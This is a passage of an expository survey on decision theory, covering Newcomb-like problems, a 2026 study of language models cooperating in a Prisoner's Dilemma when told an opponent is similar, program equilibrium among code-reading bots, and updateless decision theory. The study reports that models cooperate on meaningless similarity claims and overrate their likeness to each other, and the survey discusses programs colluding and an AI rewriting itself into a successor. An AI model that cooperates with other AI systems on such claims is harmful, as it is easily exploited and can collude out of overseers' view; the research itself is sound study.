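Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) that a common kind of learner often can't discover such links by trial and error. This learner estimates the reward for each action and increasingly favours the action with the highest estimate. They studied problems where rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its action. If the learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy in such a problem, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes is best given that the agent follows the policy.

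In their version of Newcomb's problem, let q be the probability that the learner takes one box. Taking one box then earns 10q on average and taking both earns 5 + 10q, which is more for every q, so always taking both is the only ratifiable policy. It earns 5, although always taking one box would earn 10. When the learner plays a symmetric game against an opponent that follows the same policy, that policy is ratifiable only if it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner can therefore settle only on defecting, even against its own copy. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that stops exploring could settle on taking one box, because it might never find out that taking both earns more.

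Language models can respond to a description of the link without having to learn about it from rewards. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested nine models on a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the twin payoffs. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave it a score, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own. The prompt added that the other agent would see this too, and that each was independently trying to maximise its own points. They sampled ten decisions at each similarity score.

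With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Here is what happened as the score rose:

| Model | Choices |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most often, 70% of the time, at a score of 80%, then fell back to defecting |
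| GPT-4o | Mixed the two at every level, with slightly more cooperation at higher scores |

Kundu and colleagues compare these choices with a formula that treats the score as the probability b that the other player changes its choice when the agent does. With these payoffs, cooperating is better if b is above 50%. This agrees with the 75% threshold for matching choices, because a player that copies the agent half the time and otherwise chooses at random will match it 75% of the time. When the researchers made the other player's cooperation more valuable, the formula's threshold fell to 20% or 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%.

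The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated for their own benefit. A separate model judged that most of the models rarely appealed to the players' combined payoff. It also judged that superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of explanations. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, even when the score was 100%.

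But the models were poor at judging whether a score meant anything. When Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly disregarded it, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. The wording also affected the models' choices. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage difference, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only at a difference of 0%. An agent that cooperates because of a meaningless score is easy to exploit, since anyone can claim to be similar to it.

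These five models also played each other using similarity scores based on their actual answers to test questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, their answers agreed so rarely that the models nearly always defected and averaged 1.02 points, barely above the 1 point for mutual defection. When each model instead rated its similarity to the other after reading the other's answers and reasoning, the average rose to 1.62. The models rated themselves as much more alike than their answers were. Overestimating their similarity raised their payoffs when both players did it, but would have lowered them against a player that defected.

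### Estimating a link without source code

A UDT agent knows its own source code, so it can at least state its similarity to another program as a mathematical question. Programs that can read each other's code can sometimes prove that their choices are linked. Humans can't do either, and Dai asks how they are supposed to reason about such correlations.

Some people answer that humans already choose as if for similar agents. Someone who asks "What if nobody voted?" is reasoning the way Binmore's mother encouraged him to. If two people know they share a background or learned to make decisions the same way, they have some evidence that they will choose alike. Another suggestion is that people have an intuitive sense of which other minds count as themselves.

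*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* recommends the usual way to judge whether two processes do the same thing, which is to give both a wide range of inputs, look hard for a case where they differ, and provisionally treat them as matching if none turns up. If someone claims to be a predictor, one can check their record and run randomised trials to find out whether their predictions track decisions or only something like a gene.

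These methods are easier to apply to machines than to people, who can't repeat a one-off decision under hundreds of conditions. They show only that two processes agree, which is enough for an evidential theorist. A follower of FDT also needs to know whether the agreement comes from shared reasoning, and finding that out is the unsolved problem of how to learn FDT's graph.

People may also misjudge how similar they are, as the language models did. Kundu and colleagues cite research in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday. Even accurate statistics about ordinary people may be a poor guide for someone who decides by estimating correlations, because most people don't decide that way. Their choice may be good evidence only about the few others who reason the same way, and they would still have to estimate how many such people they are likely to meet.

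## Agents that can read each other's source code

When two programs can read each other's source code, each can sometimes prove what the other will do instead of estimating how alike they are. Game theorists study this case by having each player submit a program instead of choosing an act. Each program receives the other's code as input and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though others had studied the same setting in the 1980s.

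Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, as in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. But so are two copies of CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With the twin payoffs, two CliqueBots get 2 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 1, because CliqueBot defects.

This equilibrium is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one program's code is enough to make both programs defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Players could give their programs a list of acceptable opponents, but they would have to work out in advance which programs belonged on it.

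### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that respond to what an opponent does rather than how its code is written. The simplest example is FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, so one might expect both searches to fail. In fact both succeed, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". From the two programs' code, PA can prove

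$$\Box B \to A \quad \text{and} \quad \Box A \to B.$$

PA can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable, and so is B.
2. Since B is provable, the first FairBot finds a proof of it and cooperates, so A is true.
3. Since A is provable, the second FairBot likewise cooperates, so B is true.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

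The same theorem led the agent with two bills to take the $5, but here it helps both players.

The argument does not require the two programs to be identical. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs from different axioms.

If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates, because FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates.

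However, FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They imagine someone with a cold who would rather stay at home. That person would not feel obliged to go out and infect their friends just because the virus had "cooperated" by not mutating into something worse.

PrudentBot corrects the fault by cooperating only if it can prove two things:

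- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. FairBot passes, but proving this requires the stronger axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can prove that DefectBot defects, but it can't prove that there is no proof of the opposite, since that would require proving its own consistency.

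With the twin payoffs, the program in each row gets:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program. Suppose a program acts only on what it can prove about the opponent's behaviour towards itself, and PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the program, so the program cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and must cooperate with both.

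No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent. For any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. An opponent could also cooperate only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, and it would then defect against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues don't expect such opponents to arise naturally, but they have no formal definition of optimality that excludes them.

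### Searches with a limit

FairBot may have to search through infinitely many proofs, which no real computer can do. Critch therefore studies a version that checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them proves that its opponent will cooperate. He asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do against each other when k is large. At first, all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

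The programs cooperate once k is large enough. To prove this, Critch derives a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. His result also covers programs that differ from each other, as long as each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof of the other's cooperation within its limit, and the limit grows fast enough with the length of the other program's code.

The theorem shows that a threshold for k exists but does not give its value. Levine lists finding the value as an open problem, and suggests starting by calculating the smallest k at which two specific programs cooperate. Until someone does, it is hard to know whether cooperation would take too much computation to be practical.

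### Running the other program

A program could also find out what its opponent will do by simulating it. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever acts. Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem in 2019 with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two of these programs play each other, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright. Every program before it in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate. On average, the chain contains 1/ε programs, or 20 if ε is 0.05.

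Suppose a rival program defects against this one with probability q. The simulating program then defects with probability (1 − ε)q. With the twin payoffs, the rival gains 1 whenever it defects and loses 2 whenever its opponent does, so its expected gain is

$$q - 2(1-\varepsilon)q,$$

which is never positive if ε is at most 1/2. Two simulating programs are therefore in equilibrium. But unlike FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable. DefectBot gets 1 + 2ε against it, because the program sometimes cooperates without checking.

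Simulation is more practical when the opponent is a large neural network, because an agent can run a network without being able to prove anything about it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, try another approach, in which agents' policies are readable code and language models interpret it approximately. Players don't all have to use the same method. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), also by Oesterheld, a FairBot that searches for proofs and one that simulates its opponent form a cooperative equilibrium.

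With three or more players, each simulation may start several others, and the process may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, avoid this by having each program draw a random "time step" and simulate the others only at earlier steps. The programs then behave as if they were playing a repeated game and responding to earlier rounds.

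The payoffs such programs can sustain depend on whether they share a source of random numbers. If they do, they can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the game allows, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Without shared random numbers, the range is generally narrower, but it stays the same in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's act. The twin game is one of these, because a player gets 2 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself.

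In the twin game, simulation-based programs can therefore sustain any outcome that gives both players more than 1 on average, if they choose their acts independently. These outcomes can be unequal. For example, if one player always cooperates and the other cooperates three-quarters of the time, they average 1.5 and 2.25 respectively. The theorem doesn't determine which of these equilibria the players should aim for.

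Cooper and colleagues use a story about three pirates to show what can go wrong without shared random numbers. If all three cooperate, each gets 10 gold pieces. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the cooperators with nothing. But if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, and each of the others independently notices and hires a lawyer with probability 3/4. Both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages

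$$\tfrac{9}{16}\times 9 + \tfrac{7}{16}\left(\tfrac34 \times 14 + \tfrac14 \times 10\right) = 10.75,$$

which is more than the 10 from cooperating. Punishing by defecting doesn't work either. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, no programs that use each other's code only by running it can sustain full cooperation here, as long as they don't punish others by refusing to halt. Exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain in general is still an open question.

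### Results from 2026

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled several match-ups that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left open in 2022. A computer has checked all their proofs. The main result concerns the limited version of FairBot, which they call DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), and its mirror image CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Their argument has three steps:

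1. The proof system treats "cooperate" and "defect" as interchangeable labels. Swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. Swapping the labels in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, and the reverse. A match between them therefore becomes the same match with the players' seats exchanged, which is possible only if the two programs act differently.
3. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

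This holds for every search limit. By the same symmetry, two CupodBots with a large enough limit defect against each other, just as two DupocBots cooperate. CupodBot cooperates by default, but Löb's theorem implies that each bot will find a proof that the other defects, and so will defect itself.

Another of the programs defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against every opponent once its search limit is large enough, even CooperateBot, with which Critch, Dennis and Russell had expected it to cooperate. It defects because it finds a spurious proof like the one in the two-bill problem. The sentence is provable because the program doesn't cooperate. The result also settles the match against DupocBot, in which both programs defect.

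No one yet knows whether two PrudentBots with limited searches cooperate. Each has to prove that the other's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates will fail, and this proof may exceed the search limit. Both cooperate if the proof fits within the limit and defect otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues link the answer to an open question in logic about whether a proof system can contain a proof, about n symbols long, that none of its proofs of up to n symbols derives a contradiction.

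Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace code with numbers that a learning system could adjust gradually. Each player i chooses a parameter θᵢ and cooperates with probability

$$p_i = \sigma(\theta_i + \gamma\,\theta_j),$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1, θⱼ is the other player's parameter, and γ measures how strongly a player responds to it. Suppose both parameters start near zero. If a player's own adjustment raises its chance of cooperating by a small amount d, it raises the other player's chance by γd. With the twin payoffs, this costs the player d and gains it 2γd, so selfish learning moves towards cooperation if γ is above 1/2.

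This is the threshold that EDT gave for the difference between P(C | C) and P(C | D), but here the player actually influences its opponent. The result describes only the initial direction of learning. When Todorov and colleagues let neural networks also learn how strongly to respond to each other, players that started above the threshold learned to cooperate, but those that started with no response didn't reliably do so.

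### Influence through the code

A causal theorist can accept all these theorems. Suppose a player knows that its opponent has submitted FairBot. The opponent's program reads the player's code before acting, so the player's choice causally affects what that program does. Submitting FairBot causes it to cooperate, and the player gets 2. Submitting DefectBot causes it to defect, and the player gets 1. CDT therefore recommends FairBot.

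Critch thinks the results still challenge CDT. He imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same time. He argues that neither program would have done better by printing "defect", even though neither printout affects the other, because no program can defect while FairBot cooperates with it.

The causal theorist can answer that FairBot only carries out a rule that somebody chose earlier, without reference to payoffs in the rule itself, and so doesn't decide what to print. A different printout would have required different code, which the opponent would have read. But this answer works less well for an agent that is itself a program and is still deliberating. Such an agent has to ask what would follow if its own code returned something else, and the theorems about FairBot don't cover that question.

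These results also don't show that agents who can't read each other should assume their choices are linked. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". The set-up depends on a perfectly reliable exchange of code, and people's ability to read each other is only remotely similar.

Duclaux and colleagues examine what happens when programs learn only part of the truth about each other. In one set of simulations, programs cooperated if they were at least 80% confident of facing a suitable opponent. When their information removed 47% of the uncertainty about which program they faced, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48% a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. (These figures assume that the unsettled proof searches fail. If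 they succeed, cooperation still emerges when programs know enough about each other, but there is no single threshold.)

The information matters only if it would reveal a change in behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, definite choices of program can sustain only equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. This result applies to the original twins, who may know that they are copies but choose without seeing any of each other's decisions. Any reason for them to cooperate must therefore come from something other than program equilibrium.

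## How much knowledge the agent should set aside

FairBot gains by working out what another program will do, but in other games the same ability leaves an agent worse off. UDT avoids some of this harm by having the agent choose the policy that was best before it observed anything. Which policy is best depends on the agent's prior, so anyone who applies UDT has to choose that prior. They also have to decide whether the agent should set aside mathematics it has worked out as well as what it has observed. *Logical updatelessness* means choosing a policy without conditioning on some of the mathematical facts one has computed.

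### A bet on a digit of pi

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega asks the agent for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would pay when it is even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit, and thinks odd and even equally likely, expects a policy of paying to be worth $4,950, just as with the coin. Once the agent calculates that the digit is 8, it knows that the branch in which it wins $10,000 is logically impossible.

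Omega faces a similar difficulty when the digit is odd, as the 10,001st is. To decide whether to hand over the $10,000, it has to find out what the agent would do if the digit were even. It can't learn this by just running the agent, because the agent would calculate the digit and find that it is odd. Nesov's Omega therefore edits the agent's program. It finds the part that checks whether the digit is odd, replaces the result with "no", and runs the rest.

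This works if the check is a separate piece of the program. One of Nesov's readers asks what Omega would do with a bet on whether 1 is even, since that fact is connected to everything else the agent knows about arithmetic. The reader concludes that such questions have no objective answer, because the result depends on how Omega makes the edit. If Omega only wanted to know what the agent would do if *told* that the digit was even, anyone could find out by running the agent on that input. Another suggestion gives the agent a reason to pay that doesn't involve impossible worlds. When its check returns "even", the agent can't tell whether the digit is even or Omega has edited the check, so it should act as though it doesn't know.

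In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Slepnev (2012) argues that an agent may have to set aside its knowledge of the digit, however obvious the digit becomes. Suppose an AI has to write a successor program that will face this mugging. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the successor will be able to. For the AI, making the successor pay amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi will accept, so it will write a successor that pays despite having a proof that the digit is even. If the AI would not act that way itself, it has a reason to replace itself with a program that would.

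Consistency therefore seems to require a permanent prior over mathematical statements. Slepnev finds this startling, because even if the digit were as obvious to the successor as 2 + 2 = 4, the successor would still make sacrifices for a world where 2 + 2 = 5. But the argument assumes that the AI doesn't know the digit when it writes the program. An AI that had already calculated the digit would not agree to pay, so how much mathematics the agent should set aside depends on how early it fixes its prior.

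### When computing more makes an agent poorer

Logical updatelessness would also help with *agent simulates predictor*, a version of Newcomb's problem from Gary Drescher. The predictor has less computing power than the agent but understands the agent's decision theory. The agent simulates the predictor to work out what is in the opaque box, then takes both boxes whatever it finds. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent too weak to simulate the predictor could have got $1,000,000. Setting aside only its observations doesn't help the agent, because it learned of the prediction by calculation.

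*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) gives a formal version with two proof systems, Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger, and can prove that PA is sound. The agent looks for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000, then for one that some act pays $1,000,000, and so on down, and takes the first act for which it finds a proof. The predictor fills the box only if it proves that the agent will take one box. The result depends on who has which system:

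- The agent searches ZFC proofs up to some length, and the predictor searches all PA proofs. ZFC can prove that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000, and it does so.
- The predictor searches ZFC proofs up to some length, and the agent searches all PA proofs. PA can establish what the predictor does by going through its search step by step. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, PA proves that taking both pays $1,000, and finds no proof of anything better. The agent takes both in either case, and the predictor, which can prove this, leaves the box empty.

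One could defend the agent's choice in the second case, because the agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent and so has no proof that the predictor is reliable.

### Choosing a policy before thinking for long

Garrabrant's second obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows why logical inductors don't provide the prior that UDT needs. In it, an agent who knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1 chooses between $5 and $10. A powerful predictor knows everything relevant except the bit. If the bit is 1, the agent receives a large reward provided the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0.

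Suppose the reward is $100. Before the agent sees a 0 or a 1, taking the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1 has an expected value of ½ × $5 + ½ × $110 = $57.50, while always taking the $10 is worth $10. But an agent that sees a 0 has no reward to gain, so it takes the $10. If it sees a 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done on 0. It therefore never gets the reward.

Garrabrant thinks such situations are common. People who want to be able to keep secrets sometimes behave as though they might have one even when they don't, and good poker players do something similar. An ordinary Bayesian could solve the problem by going back to its prior and choosing a policy, but a logical inductor has no comparable prior, because its prices on a given day don't come from conditioning some original distribution on what it has since proved.

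Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes using the inductor's own early prices as the prior. If the agent has time to run the inductor for n steps, it proceeds as follows:

1. Run the inductor for a much shorter time f(n), such as the logarithm of n.
2. Use the prices at that point to pick the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's later prices as input and returns an act.
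3. Run the inductor for the full n steps, give the policy the resulting prices, and do what it returns.

With logarithms to base 2, an agent with a million steps would choose its policy after about 20 steps. It still uses everything it learns in the remaining steps, but only as the policy specifies.

In the mugging on a digit of pi, the agent learns to pay if the digit is too hard to calculate in the first f(n) steps. When it simulates its predictor, it picks a policy of taking one box, because it chooses the policy before it has worked out the prediction and the predictor has time to work out the policy. It also refuses to pay in response to the letter about termites, and occasional exploration teaches it to take the $10 when it has a plain choice between two bills. Demski expects it to fail on Troll Bridge because, as long as f(n) keeps growing, the early stage will eventually find the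 proof that crossing leads to an explosion.

Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because nothing in it determines f. If the agent picks its policy too early, the prices are still chaotic and the policy may be foolish. If it waits too long, it may already know the digit. A slower-growing f lets the agent pay in muggings that depend on easier facts, but the agent then takes longer to reach sensible policies. In another of Demski's examples, a creator runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but prefers doing so to never existing. It would have to choose its policy before it could infer that it exists.

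Richard Ngo asks whether an even earlier stage could decide how to use the early stage. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, replies that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but leave the first decision to an agent that knows even less. Soto thinks the problem has no general solution. To know which information to set aside, an agent must either think about it at length, and so learn it, or start with the right prior by luck. Learning everything and then deciding what to ignore doesn't avoid this, because the decision would depend on what the agent had learned.

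### Priors that nothing can correct

There is also a case against keeping one prior forever. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) describes an Omega that comes back every week with the same offer about the same coin. The coin landed tails, so the agent pays $100 each week. If it had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 each week. By the agent's prior, each week's payment is still worth making, so an agent following UDT never stops. After 100 weeks it has handed over $10,000 for a bet it knew from the start that it had lost. Demski thinks that even people who would happily pay once may begin to feel foolish, particularly if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

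A defender of UDT can accept this result. If paying once is right, the same calculation justifies paying repeatedly, and the agent would have collected $1,000,000 over the same period if the coin had landed heads. But the calculation assumes that the prior describes the situation correctly, and Demski asks how the agent could have gotten such a prior. An agent that has to learn about its world needs a broad prior, which includes strange worlds.

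In one of these, Lizard World, lizards reward agents who follow the same policy on Earth as an ordinary updating agent. Suppose the prior gives Lizard World a probability of ½ and the reward is L dollars. Paying Omega on Earth is then worth ½ × $4,950 and refusing is worth ½ × L, so the agent refuses if L is above $4,950. If the probability is only one in a million, the agent still refuses if the reward is above about $5 billion. Years of evidence that it lives on Earth make no difference, because the agent still evaluates its policy by the prior.

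An ordinary Bayesian with a poor prior can often recover as evidence comes in. An updateless agent can also respond to evidence, but it still uses its original prior to judge which response is best. If that prior is badly wrong, nothing the agent learns later will correct how it judges its policies, so Soto's point about luck matters throughout the agent's life.

Wyeth (2025) similarly argues in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that a prior is just a set of mistaken beliefs unless it captures something about reality. In practice, reasonable priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates, but an updateless agent can't rely on this. It is also unclear how much knowledge the agent should set aside. On the strongest version of UDT, it should honour the commitments it would have made before it existed, knowing only what pure reason could tell it about the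 universe. If it also sets aside its mathematical knowledge, it may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about a theorem.

Wyeth's alternative, often called "Son of EDT", is an agent that starts with EDT and uses everything it currently knows to decide which commitments to make. Such an agent would pay in the mugging on pi if it had foreseen the mugging before calculating the digit, but it wouldn't honour commitments it had never considered. Wyeth concedes that it could inherit many of UDT's problems if it could rewrite itself from the moment of its creation, when it still knew almost nothing. Its later policy might also be a patchwork that follows no simple theory.

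### Revising the prior

Several proposals let an agent change its prior without giving up updatelessness entirely. The earliest, *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), concerns possibilities that the agent has never thought of. An agent can give a low probability to a possibility it doubts, but it has no probability for one it has never thought of. When an *open-minded* agent thinks of a new possibility, it revises its prior to include the probability it should have given that possibility at the outset, then switches to the policy that is best under the revised prior.

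Their example is a game of Chicken. A predictor either dares or swerves, and Alice then sees this and chooses for herself. If both dare, they crash and she gets −10. She gets −1 if she swerves after the predictor dares, and 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will dare whatever it does, so she plans always to dare. Then the predictor dares, and it occurs to her that it might be a "crazy" type that always does so. If c is the prior probability she thinks she should have given this type, then:

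- always daring is worth −10c
- swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1

Alice swerves if c is above 1/10. If she settles on a c of 1/20, daring is worth −0.5, so she dares and crashes. Ordinary updating on what she saw would instead have made her certain that the predictor was crazy, because a normal one would have foreseen her plan and swerved.

Open-mindedness can also make an agent exploitable. If Alice would settle on a c of 1/2, a normal predictor can dare just to make her think of the crazy type, and she will then swerve. Macé and colleagues define a variant that refuses to revise its policy when doing so would expose it to such exploitation. They prefer the original, because the variant may have to follow a policy that is bad according to the prior it now endorses. They don't settle how to choose the revised prior or how to treat mathematical facts.

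Demski's 2024 essay extends the idea from missing possibilities to doubts about the prior itself. Suppose designers want an AI to use the prior that best represents human beliefs, and have narrowed it down to two candidates. They would want the AI to find out which is right and use it. It would be a mistake for the AI to be updateless about this question and keep compromising between the two. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior they should have.

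One way to allow such learning is to have the agent's beliefs lag behind its evidence. The agent always follows UDT, but uses as its prior the beliefs it would have had at an earlier time, and that time keeps moving forward. If Omega asked for payment every week on the same coin toss, an agent with a one-year lag would pay 52 times and then stop. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent could go on paying, because each result would be too recent to be included in its prior. Demski offers the requirement that such learning happen, called *eventual learning*, mainly to show what UDT lacks, and doesn't insist that every rational agent satisfy it.

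An imaginary Bayesian in the essay objects that UDT departs from what is best in the agent's actual situation only when it has a good reason, and that eventual learning makes the agent ignore that reason. The Bayesian adds that an agent has to trust its own prior, because the prior is the most accurate description of the world it can give. Demski answers that a good reason according to the prior is not always a good reason. An agent can also expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones without knowing what they will be. But any agent that updates after a delay will sometimes wish it could bind its later self, so this approach gives up some of the consistency that made UDT attractive. The LessWrong page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* presents the family as a compromise, in which probabilities may change without the agent fully updating on its evidence.

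### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) gives a more definite rule. Its motivating case is an AI that thinks it equally likely that humans value puppies or rainbows, and will soon be able to find out which. If each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in the world where it is true, an AI following UDT will learn which is true and act on it. But "nosy" hypotheses also assign value to what the AI would have done in the other world. Making rainbows in both worlds may then have the highest expected utility, in which case the AI will make them even after finding conclusive evidence that humans value puppies.

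Geometric UDT treats the choice of policy as a negotiation between the hypotheses. If they can't agree, the AI follows the policy π₀ that an ordinary updating agent would follow. It looks for the policy π that maximises the product of each hypothesis's gain over this fallback, a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution:

$$\prod_i \big(E_i[U \mid \pi] - E_i[U \mid \pi_0]\big).$$

Here Eᵢ is the expected value if hypothesis i is true. Under each hypothesis, the AI's policy must have at least as high an expected value as updating would, so the AI can't completely ignore any hypothesis.

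Suppose that both hypotheses are nosy and each world has one unit of resources. A unit spent on puppies is worth 90 to the puppy hypothesis in either world. A unit spent on rainbows is worth 100 to the rainbow hypothesis in the rainbow world and 300 in the puppy world. Both hypotheses can gain from a trade in which the AI spends everything on puppies in the rainbow world, and in the puppy world spends a share b on rainbows and the rest on puppies. Compared with updating, the rainbow hypothesis gains 300b − 100 and the puppy hypothesis gains 90(1 − b). The product of these gains is highest when b is 2/3, and no other kind of policy gives a higher product.

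| Policy | Value if humans value rainbows | Value if humans value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| UDT (rainbows in both worlds) | 400 | 0 | 200 |
| Geometric UDT | 200 | 120 | 160 |

If humans do value puppies, 90 of the 120 comes from puppies that the AI would have made in the other world. The AI's actual world has only a third as many puppies as it would if the AI had updated. This is an improvement only for people whose values really are nosy.

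One reader of the essay objects that if both hypotheses are nosy, the AI should make whatever is cheapest. Demski agrees if the even odds are the best description of what people want. But if the odds express uncertainty about true values that people already have, Geometric UDT does at least as well as updating when judged by those values, whichever they are. They disagree over whether an agent should maximise its explicit estimate of expected utility or take a policy that it knows is better by its true values.

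The product rule fails when two hypotheses have opposed utilities. Suppose the example also includes one hypothesis under which a certain statue has positive utility and another under which it has equal negative utility. No policy can increase utility under both, so any policy that decreases it under neither has a gain of zero under each. This makes the whole product zero, and the AI no longer has a reason to prefer the trade between puppies and rainbows to plain updating. If the AI considers so many hypotheses that each one has an exact opposite, no policy improves on updating under all of them. Demski suggests bargaining only within a coalition of hypotheses that is very likely to include the true human values. The rule also has to exclude policies with negative gains under an even number of hypotheses, because two negative gains multiply to a positive number.

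Geometric UDT also doesn't settle which knowledge to set aside, because its decisions can depend on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. In counterfactual mugging, if "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, paying lowers the payoff under "tails" by $100, so the agent refuses. If they are instead two outcomes under a single hypothesis that the coin is fair, paying raises the expected payoff under that hypothesis by $4,950, so the agent pays.

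### The cost of searching all policies

Even with the right prior, an agent following UDT still has far too many policies to check one by one. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, which opens a series that a writer called Diffractor published in 2024, works out how the number grows over time. If there are |O| possible observations and |A| acts at each of n steps, the number of policies is about

$$|A|^{|O|^n}.$$

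With two observations and two acts, each extra step roughly squares the number of policies. Even a cleverer search can't in general avoid checking them all, because for any policy there is a possible environment that rewards an agent for following that policy exactly and punishes every deviation. Describing such environments takes a vast amount of data, which UDT assumes the agent's prior already contains.

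The series therefore considers only environments in which changing the agent's act in one situation has the same effect on the chance of each later observation, whatever the agent does elsewhere. With two acts, two observations and ten steps, describing such an environment takes about four million numbers instead of more than 10³⁰⁰. If the agent tracks only how its acts affect expected utility, it needs about two thousand numbers. It can then improve its policy gradually by checking, in each situation, whether taking some act slightly more often would help. This may lead to a policy that no small change improves, even though a better one exists.

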